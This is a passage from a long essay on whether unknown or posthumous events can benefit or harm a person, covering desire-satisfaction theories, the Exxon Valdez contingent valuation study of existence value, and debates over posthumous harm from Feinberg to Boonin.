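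One of his examples is the last slice of a pizza. You badly want it, but you tell your friend that you are full. You chose to give it up, and you go on preferring that choice, so in the behavioural sense you got what you most wanted. But eating the slice was what appealed to you, which is why giving it away was a small sacrifice. Another example is Warren Quinn's man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees. He takes no interest in the result, and it is hard to believe that turning on each radio improves his life.

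This rule does not exclude the desire for the stranger's recovery, because the well-wisher feels real sympathy and strongly wants it. Heathwood says he solves that problem in another way. Ruth's hope for Sam also passes easily. The rule does exclude some remote desires, such as a dutiful preference that the 29th century go well, held by someone who is unmoved by the thought.

The main objection concerns an imaginary being who plays chess superbly but never finds anything appealing. If it aims to win and does, something seems to have gone well for it. Heathwood suspects that people who think so are picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who has emotions and cries in one episode. He thinks the intuition disappears once we imagine a being that would not mind losing. His answer is convincing about chess, but less so about people who have temporarily lost the capacity to find things appealing. Suppose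 depression left Ruth unable to feel drawn to anything in her last months, and she filled in Sam's school forms anyway. It would be strange if her depression made his schooling count for less in her life. Heathwood could point to the earlier years when she did feel drawn to his future, but a parent who had been depressed since her child's birth would have no such years.

### Knowing that you have what you wanted

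Several philosophers think the well-wisher gains nothing solely because he never learns that the stranger has recovered. In 2006, Heathwood proposed that people benefit from believing, while they have a desire, that it is satisfied, whether or not it is. On this view, the stranger's recovery does not benefit the well-wisher, but a false belief that a desire is satisfied is as good for someone as a true one. The visitor who lied to Ruth about a rich cousin did as much for her as a real cousin's money would have, provided that she believed him. Lukas objects that, on this view, the deceived businessman would have nothing more to gain from the genuine love and respect he wants.

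*Utilitas* published a stricter version in 2023. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* requires that the desire really be satisfied and that the person know it. You benefit at a given time from the satisfaction of a desire for something only if:

1. You are aware at that time that the thing is the case.
2. You are aware at that time that you desire it.

Awareness here is a conscious form of knowledge, so you cannot be aware of something false, and a lucky guess does not count as awareness. Together, the two conditions also require that you still have the desire while what you desire is the case.

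One argument for the rule compares the stranger with an author in a repressive country who for years has wanted nothing more than for his manuscript to reach readers. A friend smuggles it abroad, where it does very well, but the author never finds out. Unlike the desire for the stranger's recovery, his desire is about his own life, and he has worked for it. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* nevertheless concludes that neither person benefits, since neither knows that the desire was satisfied. Readers who feel sorry for the author may feel sorry that he never heard the news, and they can still think that the book's success was good for him. Many would also say that he would have been worse off if the police had found the manuscript and burned it without his ever learning of it.

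The other arguments rely more directly on the difference that knowledge makes. The twins Ann and Beth have exactly the same desires, including a desire that their town renovate its park. Workers have started on the park, but only Ann knows, and she seems better off. Another person believes, on excellent but misleading evidence, that none of his desires are satisfied, when all of them are. He is miserable every day, and it is hard to call his life perfect. It would also seem foolish to accept a dollar to forget that your desires are satisfied, though anyone who thinks such knowledge worthless should be willing to.

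These arguments show that it is good to know, but give much less support to the claim that nothing is good for us unless we know about it. Ann presumably enjoys the news about the park, and nearly every theory of welfare can count her enjoyment as good for her. The miserable man surely wanted not to be miserable, so it is not clear that all his desires were satisfied.

*Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) offers a good counterexample to any rule that requires a belief about whether the desire is satisfied. Two businessmen want love and respect, and both suspend judgement about whether they have them. Only the first man has them. On such a rule, neither man gains or loses anything, yet the first man's life seems better. The stricter 2023 version has the same problem because it requires awareness, which entails belief.

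Strangely, the stricter rule can still imply that the betrayed husband was harmed. If his wife had loved him, he would have known it in the ordinary way, and having his desire knowingly satisfied would have been good for him. Her contempt deprived him of this good, which is a harm according to comparativism, even though he noticed nothing. The argument works only if a loved husband can know that his wife loves him even though he could not have detected a perfect pretence. Lukas, discussing a similar proposal by L.W. Sumner, assumes that such a husband would not know.

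The rule cannot do this for Ruth. On her deathbed she could know that the money for Sam's schooling was in the bank, and this could benefit her then, but she could not know that he would be well at thirty. By the time he was thirty, she was dead and knew nothing. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* treats the exclusion of posthumous benefit as an advantage of requiring a desire and its object to coincide in time, while Lukas counts it as a disadvantage.

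### Two ways to keep every desire

Lukas thinks all these restrictions either let irrelevant-looking desires back in or give up what made the desire theory attractive. He defends the unrestricted theory by accepting that the stranger's recovery is good for the well-wisher, though only slightly. A person has an enormous number of desires over a lifetime, and the strongest tend to concern their own body, work, family and friends. A single wish for a stranger is so small by comparison that we mistake the tiny benefit of its being satisfied for none.

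This reply works best if the wish is weak, as Lukas stipulates. In Parfit's original case, though, the well-wisher strongly wants the stranger to recover. Yu makes the problem worse by imagining a man who likes meeting strangers, forms a strong desire about the life of each one, and never sees any of them again. If all these desires are satisfied, Lukas has to say that the man benefits a great deal, which seems false.

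Yu therefore adds a desire that the story leaves out. People who want something usually also want to know whether they have got it. The well-wisher never finds out, and this unsatisfied second desire offsets part of the benefit. If the wish for the recovery has a strength of 5 and the wish to know has a strength of 3, he gains 5 − 3 = 2. Had he heard the good news, he would have gained 5 + 3 = 8. On this account, readers think he gains nothing because 2 is small compared with the usual 8.

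The explanation is ingenious and naturally accounts for why hearing the good news would matter so much. But it does not reduce what the recovery itself is worth to the well-wisher. If the stranger had died, the well-wisher would not have heard about that either, so his total would have been −5 − 3 = −8. The difference between the two outcomes is 2 − (−8) = 10, the same as it would be without the desire to know. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* makes the same point with two copies of a man who wants the number of atoms to be prime. The number is prime in only one copy's world, and neither copy knows anything about it. The desire to know is frustrated in both, so the theory still implies that one copy is better off.

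The same paper discusses creatures that cannot want to know things. A dog wants its owner to be home, and the owner is hiding in the bathroom. If the dog has no concept of knowledge, it has no frustrated desire to know, so on Yu's account nothing offsets the benefit of its satisfied desire. Yet the dog seems to gain nothing until the owner comes out. Yu claims only that people usually want to know, and could accept that the dog benefits a little, but this seems hard to believe.

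Yu also admits that the offset is small for people who care much more about whether future generations flourish than about finding out whether they will, as their willingness to spend money on the first and not the second can show. The theory then implies that these people benefit a great deal from a future they will never see, so Yu does not claim complete success. A reader who thinks that Ruth gained a great deal from Sam's happiness may not regard this implication as a defect, at least in her case.

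### The verdicts side by side

| Which desires count | Is the stranger's recovery good for the well-wisher? | Is Sam's adult happiness good for Ruth? | A hard case for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them (Lukas, Yu) | Yes, though less than one would expect | Yes, and very good | The man with strong wishes for many strangers |
| Those whose object requires you to exist (Overvold) | No | No | The fan whose team wins |
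| Those about your own life (Parfit) | No | Yes, if she wanted to succeed as his mother | The wish to live in a world where the stranger recovers |
| Those that are aims you have worked for (Griffin, Scanlon) | No | Yes | The father who dies before the birth |
| Those whose object genuinely attracts you (Heathwood) | Yes, unless he adds a further rule | Yes, unless he adds a further rule | The chess player whom nothing attracts |
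| Those you believe are satisfied (Heathwood in 2006) | No | No, but her belief that he would be happy was | The deceived businessman |
| Those you know are satisfied, while you have them (*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*) | No | No | The two businessmen who suspend judgement |

Rules that require belief or awareness exclude the stranger's case because the person who cared never finds out what happened, which is also true of every event after a person's death. Such a rule can count Ruth's case only if it drops the requirement for the dead alone, and that seems hard to justify. So a philosopher who adopts such a rule because of the stranger also rules out posthumous benefit, perhaps without having thought about wills or children.

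Rules about aims, or about one's own life in Parfit's sense, depend on what a person wanted and did while alive. Ruth's death changes neither, so these rules can exclude her desire about the stranger and still count her desire about Sam. But if an aunt raised Sam after Ruth died and deserves all the credit for how he turned out, a rule that rewards Ruth's efforts gives Ruth little, even though her desire was fully satisfied. Similarly, someone who badly wants a distant coast to stay clean, but has never seen it or done anything to protect it, gains nothing under either rule if it stays clean.

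## The Exxon Valdez spill and the value of places people never visit

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Most Americans had never visited the Sound and never would, but many cared about the damage, and the State of Alaska wanted Exxon to pay for their loss as well as for the losses of fishermen and tourists. Economists therefore had to estimate what a clean coast is worth to people who will never see it.

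### Existence value

Existence value is what people would pay for something to exist or be preserved even though they will never use or see it. The idea goes back to "Conservation Reconsidered", a 1967 paper by the economist John Krutilla. Resource economists had mostly worried about running out of raw materials. In a passage quoted by Banzhaf (2017), Krutilla suggested that technology might have made this worry outdated, and that the main problem was now to provide the amenities of unspoiled nature. He observed that many people get satisfaction from just knowing that some wilderness remains, even if they would be appalled to find themselves in it. Most economists remember the paper for its list of reasons for valuing nature, according to Resources' *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50* (2017), an article from the research institute where he worked.

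Economists can estimate what a fishing trip is worth to an angler from what the angler spends to get there. Someone who is just glad that a coast is there spends nothing on it, so economists have to ask what it is worth to them. In 1989 a federal appeals court held in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* that polluters could owe damages for the losses of such people, which lawyers call lost passive use. The answers could therefore affect how much a polluter owed.

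The federal rules on damages defined existence value as the value held by people who do not plan to use a resource but "are willing to pay to know that the resource would continue to exist". *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) cites this definition without remarking on the word "know". But paying for a coast in Alaska to be clean is different from paying to know that it is clean, because only the knowledge requires the person to learn about the coast's condition.

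### How the Alaska study put a price on the coast

Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something no market sells. The name reflects the fact that the answers are contingent on the situation the survey describes. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, explain how they did this for Alaska. After eighteen months of focus groups and pilot surveys, professional interviewers visited a random sample of American homes. They completed 1,043 interviews, a response rate of 75.2%. Each interview took about forty minutes and went roughly like this:

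1. The interviewer described the Sound and the spill, using maps and photographs. Respondents heard that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that it threatened no Alaskan bird species with extinction, and that bird numbers would recover within three to five years.
2. The interviewer proposed a programme to prevent a second such spill. For ten years, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound. Oil companies would pay a special tax, and each household would pay a federal tax once.
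3. The interviewer gave reasons for voting against the programme, such as having more important uses for the money, so that nobody would feel awkward about refusing.
4. The respondent said how they would vote if the programme cost their household a certain amount. The researchers had randomly assigned each home a price of $10, $30, $60 or $120.
5. People who voted for the programme then considered a higher price, and everyone else considered a lower one.
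6. Respondents explained their votes, and those who only weakly supported the programme could change their minds.

The share voting for the programme fell from 67% at $10 to 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120. Using the answers to both prices, Carson and colleagues estimated that the median household would pay about $30. They multiplied the median by the country's nearly 91 million English-speaking households, and their original report gave the loss as at least $2.8 billion. Another team valued the recreation lost in the Sound at only $4 million.

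The researchers chose methods to keep their estimate low. They showed no pictures of oiled birds and counted "don't know" as a vote against. They also asked what people would pay to prevent a spill, although the proper measure of a loss is what people would accept as compensation for it, which is usually more. Using the median lowered the estimate most, because the median doesn't reflect how much the strongest supporters would pay.

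The 2003 paper therefore also estimated the mean. The most cautious method assumes that each household would pay only the lowest amount consistent with its answers. About 29% of households fall between $0 and $5, so they count as zero, while the 8.8% who would pay more than $250 count as exactly $250. The sum over all the brackets is:

0.029 × 5 + 0.150 × 10 + 0.157 × 30 + 0.157 × 60 + 0.132 × 120 + 0.088 × 250 ≈ $53.60

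| Measure | Per household | National total |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $30 | $2.8 billion |
| Lowest mean consistent with the answers | $53.60 | $4.87 billion |
| Mean from a fitted statistical curve | $79.20 | $7.19 billion |

About $22 of the $53.60 comes from the 8.8% of respondents in the top bracket, so the larger totals depend heavily on what a small group said in interviews.

It is hard to know how much the study affected the settlement. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson 2012) says that Exxon saw the results and that the parties then settled for approximately $3 billion. Only $1 billion of that was for damages and restitution, though the total is close to the study's $2.8 billion. The other $2 billion or so was Exxon's spending on response and restoration, and at a trial the two sides would have argued over how much of it counted. The case never went to trial, so no court ruled on the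 $2.8 billion. Carson led the economic part of the government's case, so he is not a neutral source on the study's influence. The public version of the report, *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues 1992), came out about a year after the settlement.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Exxon paid for research too. In the best-known experiment, Desvousges and colleagues surveyed 1,205 people at two shopping malls in Atlanta about ponds of waste oil in the south-western United States, where migrating waterfowl land and die. They told each person that covering the ponds would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. People offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The median offer was $25 in all three groups. If the answers measured how much people valued the birds, people should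 have offered noticeably more to save a hundred times as many.

The same team asked 1,607 other people about cleaning up after oil spills. They would pay no more for a programme covering all spills than for one covering only small spills. Their answers also depended on how the question was asked. When asked whether they would pay $1,000, 34% said yes, but only 3% of those who named their own price offered that much. This is worrying for a study that relied on yes-or-no votes, though in the first Alaskan pilot survey nobody was willing to pay $1,000.

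Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch reported in 1992 that the amount people would pay for a public good depended on whether they valued it alone or as part of something larger. They also asked separate groups to rate the moral satisfaction of contributing to various causes, and these ratings predicted fairly well which causes other people would pay more for. They concluded that respondents were buying the moral satisfaction of contributing, and that their answers did not measure the economic value of the goods.

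Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman argued in 1994 that such surveys do not measure preferences. They suggested that respondents might instead be expressing a general attitude, enjoying the feeling of supporting a good cause, reacting to the oil company's conduct, or making a rough judgement about what would be good for the country.

Carson replies that the questionnaires in the bird experiment also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population. Someone who cares about the population more than about each bird might reasonably value these about the same. Michael Hanemann repeated the experiment with 1% and 10% of the population and found a sizeable difference in what people would pay. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, Carson also collected more than thirty comparisons in which separate groups valued a smaller and a larger version of the same thing,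 and the larger one drew significantly higher payments. In two big studies, of polluted seabed off Los Angeles and a conservation zone in Australia, people valued the larger version almost twice as highly.

These results refute the claim that people always ignore the size of what they are paying for. They are weaker evidence that the amounts are right, since nobody knows how much more a rational person would pay for twice as much seabed. Carson also reports 616 comparisons between survey answers and estimates from people's behaviour. The survey values were 11% lower on average. But this check works only for things people use, such as fishing sites. For existence value, the closest equivalent is a handful of American ballot measures that economists have matched with surveys. The surveys predicted those votes well.

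The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which was writing new rules on oil-spill damages, asked a panel chaired by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to settle the matter. In 1993 the panel concluded that a well-conducted study could be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment". It set strict conditions, most of which the Alaska study already met. The main one it did not meet was that a study for use in court should test, using separate groups, whether people offer to pay more for a larger good.

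The argument has continued. In 2012 Carson wrote that research had resolved the big questions in the method's favour or traced them to quirks that also affect people in ordinary markets. Hausman's article in the same journal issue was subtitled "From Dubious to Hopeless". The dispute then moved to a stricter test, in which what people will pay for one part of a good, plus what they will pay for the rest once they have that part, must equal what they will pay for the whole. Desvousges and two co-authors reported in 2015 that a survey about water quality failed it. Carson points out that students fail the same test with coffee and pizza. In February 2024 Whitehead was still defending his criticism of the 2015 result, conceding one mistake but denying that it changed his conclusions.

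### A clean coast or a warm glow

Economists use James Andreoni's term "warm glow" for the pleasure of having contributed. If people pay for this feeling, as Kahneman and Knetsch argue, we can learn little from their payments about benefits they never feel. The table separates this pleasure from two other things a voter might be paying for.

| What the voter wants | Does the coast have to be clean? | Does the voter have to learn of it? |
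|---|---|---|
| To feel that she has helped | No, if she believes that she helped | No, but she has to feel it |
| To know that the coast is clean | Yes | Yes |
| The coast to be clean | Yes | No |

A hedonist can easily explain why a good feeling benefits the voter who gets it. Hedonists can also explain the benefit to Krutilla's wilderness lovers, who enjoy knowing that the wilderness is there. Of these people, only a voter who wants the coast itself to be clean can have her desire satisfied without ever knowing it.

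The evidence about birds does not show whether respondents wanted to protect the birds or to feel good about helping. People might well feel better about helping a hundred times as many birds, so a survey can pass the panel's test even if they are paying only for that feeling. Someone who wants no species to die out could also offer the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, because neither loss threatened a species.

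The Alaska interviews also recorded how well people thought the escort ships would work. According to the statistical model, those who thought the ships would prevent no damage would pay only about a sixth as much as similar people who thought they would prevent a great deal. This difference fits concern for the coast, but it also fits paying for the good feeling of giving, since few people get that feeling from paying for something they consider useless.

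To tell the motives apart, we need a choice between having the feeling and protecting the coast. Suppose a voter can pay $30 for one of two programmes. The first uses ships that work, but she will forget about it and never hear of the Sound again. The second uses ships that don't work, but every year she will read a convincing report that they have kept the coast clean. If she wants only the feeling, she should choose the second. Many people would probably choose the first, though the experience machine studies suggest that their answers would vary with the wording.

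People probably want more than the glow. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler pointed out that we enjoy getting certain things because we already want them. Someone who didn't care at all about seabirds would have no reason to feel good about saving them, so the glow is evidence that people care about the coast. However, the amount they pay might still depend on how good they expect to feel.

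### Whether the coast is good for the payer

Even if all 1,043 respondents simply wanted the coast to be clean and answered accurately, that would not show that a clean coast was good for them. An article in Choices (1993), a magazine about agricultural economics, defends counting passive use by arguing that it is firmly grounded in utility theory. That is true, but in that theory a person's utility is higher whenever they get something they prefer, whatever their reason for preferring it.

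Amartya Sen explained in 1977 why a person's motive matters. If the thought of oiled birds makes you miserable, saving them benefits you by sparing you that misery, and Sen called this motive sympathy. If the thought doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think it is wrong to let the birds die and are ready to act, he called your motive commitment. Either motive could lead someone to vote for a $30 tax. According to Resources' *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill*, people who never visit the Sound may value it out of a sense of stewardship or for the sake of future generations, which both sound more like commitment. Similarly, a childless woman who votes to raise her own taxes for the local school may think the money well spent without thinking that she benefited.

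The $2.8 billion could therefore accurately measure what Americans would give up to protect the Sound and still overstate how much worse off the spill made them. A hedonist can accept the whole figure as a measure of concern without treating it as a measure of lost welfare, and a desire theorist who counts only some desires can say the same about part of it. The survey also couldn't measure an unfelt loss directly, because interviewers had to tell people about the damage before asking about it.

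The law on damages does not depend on settling this. Government trustees must spend the money on restoring the damaged resources or acquiring similar ones, so no household received a cheque for $30. This way of compensating 91 million households makes more sense if they shared a concern for the coast than if each suffered a separate loss in its own life, because restoring the coast gives them what they wanted.

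After the spill, the Coast Guard set up an escort programme much like the one in the survey. In 1992 a tanker leaving Valdez had trouble with its steering and came within about 100 feet of the rocks before its escort ship pushed it clear. Few of the people who had voted for the programme are likely to have heard about this. On the unrestricted desire-satisfaction theory, the escort's crew benefited every respondent who still wanted the Sound to stay clean, some of them considerably, but on Parfit's Success Theory most of them did not benefit. The programme in the survey was to last ten years, and some of the older respondents must have expected to die before it ended, but nobody asked them whether they were paying only for the years they expected to live.

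## A life's work that collapses after its maker dies

People who found a charity, a college or a newspaper usually hope that it will outlive them. In *Harm and Self-Interest* (1977), an essay on what counts as harm in law, Joel Feinberg imagined a man who spends thirty years building up an institution, partly for the good he thinks it does and partly for his own glory. In Case A, the institution collapses a month before he dies, ruining his reputation, but his friends hide the news and he dies contented. In Case B, the institution flourishes until his death, begins to fail a month later and collapses within a year, discrediting him just as much as in Case A.

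Feinberg expected few people to deny that the collapse in Case A harmed the founder. In Case B, the collapse damages the same interests to the same extent, and the founder again never learns of it, because he is dead. Feinberg saw no relevant difference between the two cases and concluded that the collapse in Case B harmed the founder too.

### What can still go wrong for the founder

Feinberg held that harming people means thwarting their interests, and that they have an interest in whatever they have a stake in. Wanting something badly is not enough to give someone a stake in it. He thought, for example, that few football fans have a stake in their team's victory unless they have bet on it. A stake usually requires a lasting want that the person can reasonably hope to see fulfilled and can do something about. This requirement is close to the rule about aims that Griffin and Scanlon favoured,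 and the founder easily meets it.

Death defeats most of a person's interests, because most of them require the person to be there. Someone who wants to write an excellent book doesn't get what they want if another person writes it. But Feinberg thought some interests could still be advanced or harmed after death, including interests in a cause, the welfare of loved ones and a good name. The founder's wish for his institution to last can therefore go unfulfilled after he dies, even though his wish to run it ended with his death. Ruth's hope for Sam can also be fulfilled or thwarted after her death.

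Case A is a fair comparison only if the collapse makes no difference to the founder's last month. Kultgen (2022), in *Posthumous Repugnancy*, points out that being unaware of an event differs from being unaffected by it. A man who never hears a slander may still lose friends and invitations because of it, and those losses could explain why it seems to harm him. The dead are unaffected as well as unaware. So the founder's friends have to hide the collapse perfectly, his salary has to keep arriving, and nobody can visit him less often. Many people will still think the collapse harmed him, but with less confidence than Feinberg expected.

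Feinberg offered a third case for readers who were not convinced. In Case C, malicious conspirators cause the collapse after the founder's death by spreading lies about him and breaking promises they had made to him. Feinberg asked whom they had betrayed, if not the founder. If the founder can be wronged even though he no longer exists, Feinberg saw no reason why his nonexistence should prevent us from saying he was harmed.

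This argument is weaker than the comparison between A and B. Heathwood (2026) observes in *Posthumous Harm* that breaking a promise or violating someone's rights might be wrong without harming anyone. Duties to the dead may therefore rest on something other than harm. Heathwood also observes that a sceptic can reverse the argument and conclude that we cannot wrong the dead because we cannot harm them.

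### Epicurus's argument

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because it has not come while we exist and we no longer exist once it has come. He was writing about death itself, but the argument applies at least as well to what happens later. With the assumptions about causes that modern critics of posthumous harm rely on, it runs:

1. An event can harm a person only by having a causal effect on them.
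2. Nothing can have a causal effect on a person at a time when they do not exist.
3. Nothing can have a causal effect on a person at a time before it happens.
4. People do not exist after they die.
5. So an event after a person's death has no causal effect on them at any time.
6. So an event after a person's death cannot harm them.

A hedonist can accept every step of the argument and still think that dying young was terrible for someone, because a longer life would have contained more pleasure.

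Premise 1 implies that the founder is not harmed in Case A either if his friends hide the collapse perfectly, because the collapse then has no causal effect on him. Anyone who agrees with Feinberg that the founder is harmed in Case A must therefore reject premise 1. To deny that he is harmed in Case B, they need the existence requirement, which is met in Case A because the founder is still alive when the institution collapses.

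That requirement is only that the person exists when things go badly for them; they need not exist when the cause occurs. Heathwood gives the example of a company that dumps toxic waste near a house where a boy called Jules will be born two years later. The waste can harm Jules because he exists by the time he falls ill. Ernest Partridge, who criticised Feinberg in 1981, used the same point to distinguish the dead from future generations. Neither group exists now, but we can still affect how future people's lives go, whereas the lives of the dead are complete.

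### Who suffers the harm

Anyone who thinks the collapse in Case B harmed the founder has to explain who was harmed, since he was already dead. In the 1977 essay, Feinberg suggested that the true subjects of harm are interests, and that people are harmed only as the owners of harmed interests. When Cain punches Abel on the nose, the blow directly harms Abel's interest in an undamaged nose. If an interest can outlive its owner, the collapse can still harm the founder's interest, and Feinberg thought we could ascribe that harm to the dead man much as we charge his debts to his estate.

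Partridge replied that an interest has to matter to someone, and that a dead founder no longer exists to have an interest in the institution. An estate can pay a debt after a death because the money is still there, but the founder's concern for his institution is gone. Partridge also used Feinberg's own principle against him, since Feinberg had written in 1974 that a being without awareness, belief or desire can have no interests.

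In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg agreed that he had been mistaken to call interests the subjects of harm, which he wrote suggested "a bizarre ontological reification", as if each interest were a small person. He adopted the answer George Pitcher gave in the same year, that the collapse harms the ante-mortem person, the founder as he was while alive and wanted his work to last. This gives the harm a subject who existed and cared, without supposing that anything bad happened to his corpse.

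Other philosophers have looked for a subject that survives death. Daniel Sperling proposes a "Human Subject" that exists at all times but not physically. Christopher Frugé once argued that people continue after death as abstract objects. Heathwood asks whether the founder would literally become an abstract object and, if not, why harming that object should count as harming him. It is also hard to see how an unconscious abstract object could be badly off. Raymond Belliotti more modestly proposes that a collapse can damage the founder's biographical life, which continues after his biological life ends, but he denies that this harms the founder.

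| Reply to Epicurus | Premise it rejects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People survive death in some form | 4 | It needs an afterlife |
| A non-physical subject remains (Sperling, and Frugé at first) | 4 | It is unclear that harming this subject harms the person |
| The interest itself suffers the harm (Feinberg in 1977) | 1 | The interest no longer belongs to anyone |
| No subject has to exist when the harm occurs (Harriet Baber, and Frugé now) | 1 | It gives up the existence requirement |
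| The ante-mortem person suffers the harm (Pitcher, Feinberg in 1984) | 1 | It needs a theory of welfare on which unfelt events count |

Some African traditions complicate the afterlife reply. According to Chan's *David Boonin, Dead Wrong* (2023), they hold that the "living dead" remain persons for as long as the living remember them. On that view, forgetting them would be a further way to harm them.

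None of these replies rejects premise 3, although critics often accuse defenders of the ante-mortem view of rejecting it. The collapse happens after the founder dies, so the critics think it could have harmed him while he was alive only by causing something in the past.

### Making something true without causing it

James Stacey Taylor, a critic of posthumous harm, presses this objection. Olick explains it in a review of Taylor's 2012 book *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*, using an example from Dorothy Grover. If evidence that emerges after a man's death proves he was a murderer, we can rightly say he was a murderer while he was alive. According to Taylor, this only describes the man, whereas harming someone involves causing something, and nothing that happens after a person's death can cause them to have been worse off before it.

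Defenders answer that the collapse causes nothing in the past. Suppose the founder believed on his deathbed that his institution would last a century. The collapse makes this belief false without causing any change in his brain. In the same way, it frustrates his desire for the institution to last. Defenders add a principle that Heathwood spells out: a person who has a frustrated desire at some time is harmed at that time in virtue of having it. On this principle, the founder is harmed while he is alive and has the desire, though some other defenders of posthumous harm date the harm differently.

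This answers the causal objection, but it relies mostly on the added principle, which Taylor has no reason to accept. He is a hedonist, so he thinks a frustrated desire that changes nobody's experience harms nobody, whether the person who had it is alive or dead. The dispute about backward causation therefore becomes a dispute about welfare. People who already think the unfelt collapse in Case A harmed the founder have little reason to worry about the causal objection.

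Joan Callahan raised a different objection in 1987, arguing that if the conspirators in Case C harmed the founder while he was alive, they would have been blameworthy then, before they had done anything wrong. Belliotti replies that people can become blameworthy when they act, even if the harm comes earlier. The case of Jules supports his reply because it shows that blame and harm can occur at different times. The company that poisoned Jules was to blame from the day it dumped the waste, two years before there was anyone to harm. It is admittedly stranger for the harm to come first.

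Taylor also tries to explain why posthumous harm seems possible. He distinguishes harm *to* a person, which makes their experience worse, from harm *for* a person, which only thwarts their interests. In his terms, the collapse in Case B is a harm for the founder but not to him, and it does not reduce his well-being. Taylor adds that people often value their projects for reasons unrelated to their own welfare. This point, which resembles Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment, fits the founder's wish to do good. It fits his wish for glory less well, because he wanted glory for himself.

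Olick suspects that there may be no real difference between "harm to" and "harm for". He also objects that Taylor puts the burden of proof on defenders of the common view when it should fall on the challenger. Neither objection refutes Taylor. Philosophers who distinguish a person's welfare from the other things that person cares about need a distinction of this kind, and a widespread belief about the dead can still be mistaken.

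### Boonin's three steps

David Boonin begins his book *Dead Wrong* (2019) with a real case of a life's work. The painter Clyfford Still spent most of his career trying to ensure that a single museum would keep all his art together or, failing that, that nobody would see it. He got his wish about thirty years after he died, and it covered roughly 2,400 works. Boonin thinks that this was good for Still, and that scattering the collection would have harmed him. Timmerman (2022), in *David Boonin*, a review of the book, sets out the argument:

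1. One person's act can inflict unfelt harm on another.
2. If so, the Desire Satisfaction Principle is true: if an act frustrates someone's desire, it harms them.
3. If that principle is true, an act can harm someone even if it takes place after they are dead.

It follows that an act can harm someone who is already dead.

**Unfelt harm.** Boonin supports the first step with the example of Bob, whose partner Carol promises to be faithful but secretly cheats on him, without affecting his experience. He compares Bob with Rob, whose life is the same except that his partner is faithful. Chan replies that Carol's broken promise may explain why she acted wrongly, whether or not she harmed Bob. Chan adds that this hardly weakens Boonin's position, because breaking a promise to a dead person would be wrong for the same reason. But that supports only the claim that we can wrong the dead. Nobody breaks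 a promise in Case B, so if the wrongness of Carol's act explains our reaction to Bob, we have no reason left to think that the collapse harmed the founder.

**From unfelt harm to desire.** The second step works only if the desire theory best explains Bob's loss. Chan suggests a rival explanation, that honest relationships are good for people whether or not they want them. She thinks an objective-list theory of this kind would also imply posthumous harm, but only some lists do. Bob's relationship is dishonest while he is in it, whereas the founder has no relationships left when his institution collapses. If honest relationships were the only relevant item on the list, Bob could suffer an unfelt harm but the founder could not.

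A list of what is good and bad for people can include things that happen to them after death. Barbara Baum Levenbook thinks that degradation is bad for people in itself, and according to Heathwood she holds that the dead can be degraded. She intends her argument in *Welfare and Harm After Death* to work whichever view of when such a harm occurs is correct. Public disgrace might count as degradation whether or not the founder cared what people thought of him. But then something can be bad for a person who would have been indifferent to it, which many philosophers find hard to believe.

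To handle Parfit's stranger on the train, Boonin counts only desires for things that are relevant to the person's own life. Few would deny that a founder's institution is relevant to his life, and Still's paintings were plainly relevant to his. But as the problems with Parfit's Success Theory showed, it is hard to say exactly what makes something relevant.

The third step, from frustrated desires to posthumous harm, looks obvious because people have desires about what happens after they die, and later events can frustrate them. Boonin agrees with Pitcher that the harm falls on the living person who had the desire, although he rejects some of the details. He also offers a new reply to the objection that harm must obey the laws of physical causation. If Carol cheats on Bob from a thousand miles away, she harms him immediately, although no physical cause could reach him so fast. Anyone who accepts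 this cannot reject posthumous harm just because it violates those laws.

Timmerman finds this comparison impeccable but remarks that it might be a better argument against the desire theory than for posthumous harm. A sceptic can say that pointing to a second impossible kind of influence does not make the first more plausible. The defender's best answer is that neither Carol nor the collapse physically influences anybody, but this again relies on the idea that a frustrated desire is bad in itself.

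Chan raises another puzzle about the third step. According to presentism, only present things exist, so there are no past people. If Boonin's position is compatible with presentism, it implies that we can wrong somebody who does not exist in any sense. However, presentists also have to explain how it can be true that Clyfford Still painted anything, so this problem is more about the past in general than about harm.

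Overall, Timmerman thinks the argument will mainly persuade people who are already close to the desire theory. That seems right, and it makes the argument less of a proof than its form suggests. But the argument is still useful in its conditional form: if someone thinks Bob lost out because he did not get what he wanted, they have no good reason to deny that people can lose out in the same way after death, unless they can explain why desires stop counting once the person who had them is gone.

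### What the reader knows and the founder doesn't

Partridge thought Feinberg had linked the living and the dead so closely that unfelt slander must harm both or neither. He was reluctant to deny that it harms the living, but he preferred this to saying that the dead have interests. He then tried to explain why the denial sounds absurd. Readers of Feinberg's story know about the slander, and they find it hard to see the victim's life as he does, as if nothing had happened. They may also suspect that he will find out. The harm seems to fade if the slanderers live so far away, and know so little about him, that he never could. Partridge added that Feinberg had told the story about himself, and that people would be less inclined to see harm in a story about someone else.

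Psychologists have inadvertently tested part of this explanation. Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, asked 68 students at the University of Pennsylvania to read 18 short life stories and rate each from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how good the life was when they imagined it as their own, how much total happiness it contained and how much unhappiness.

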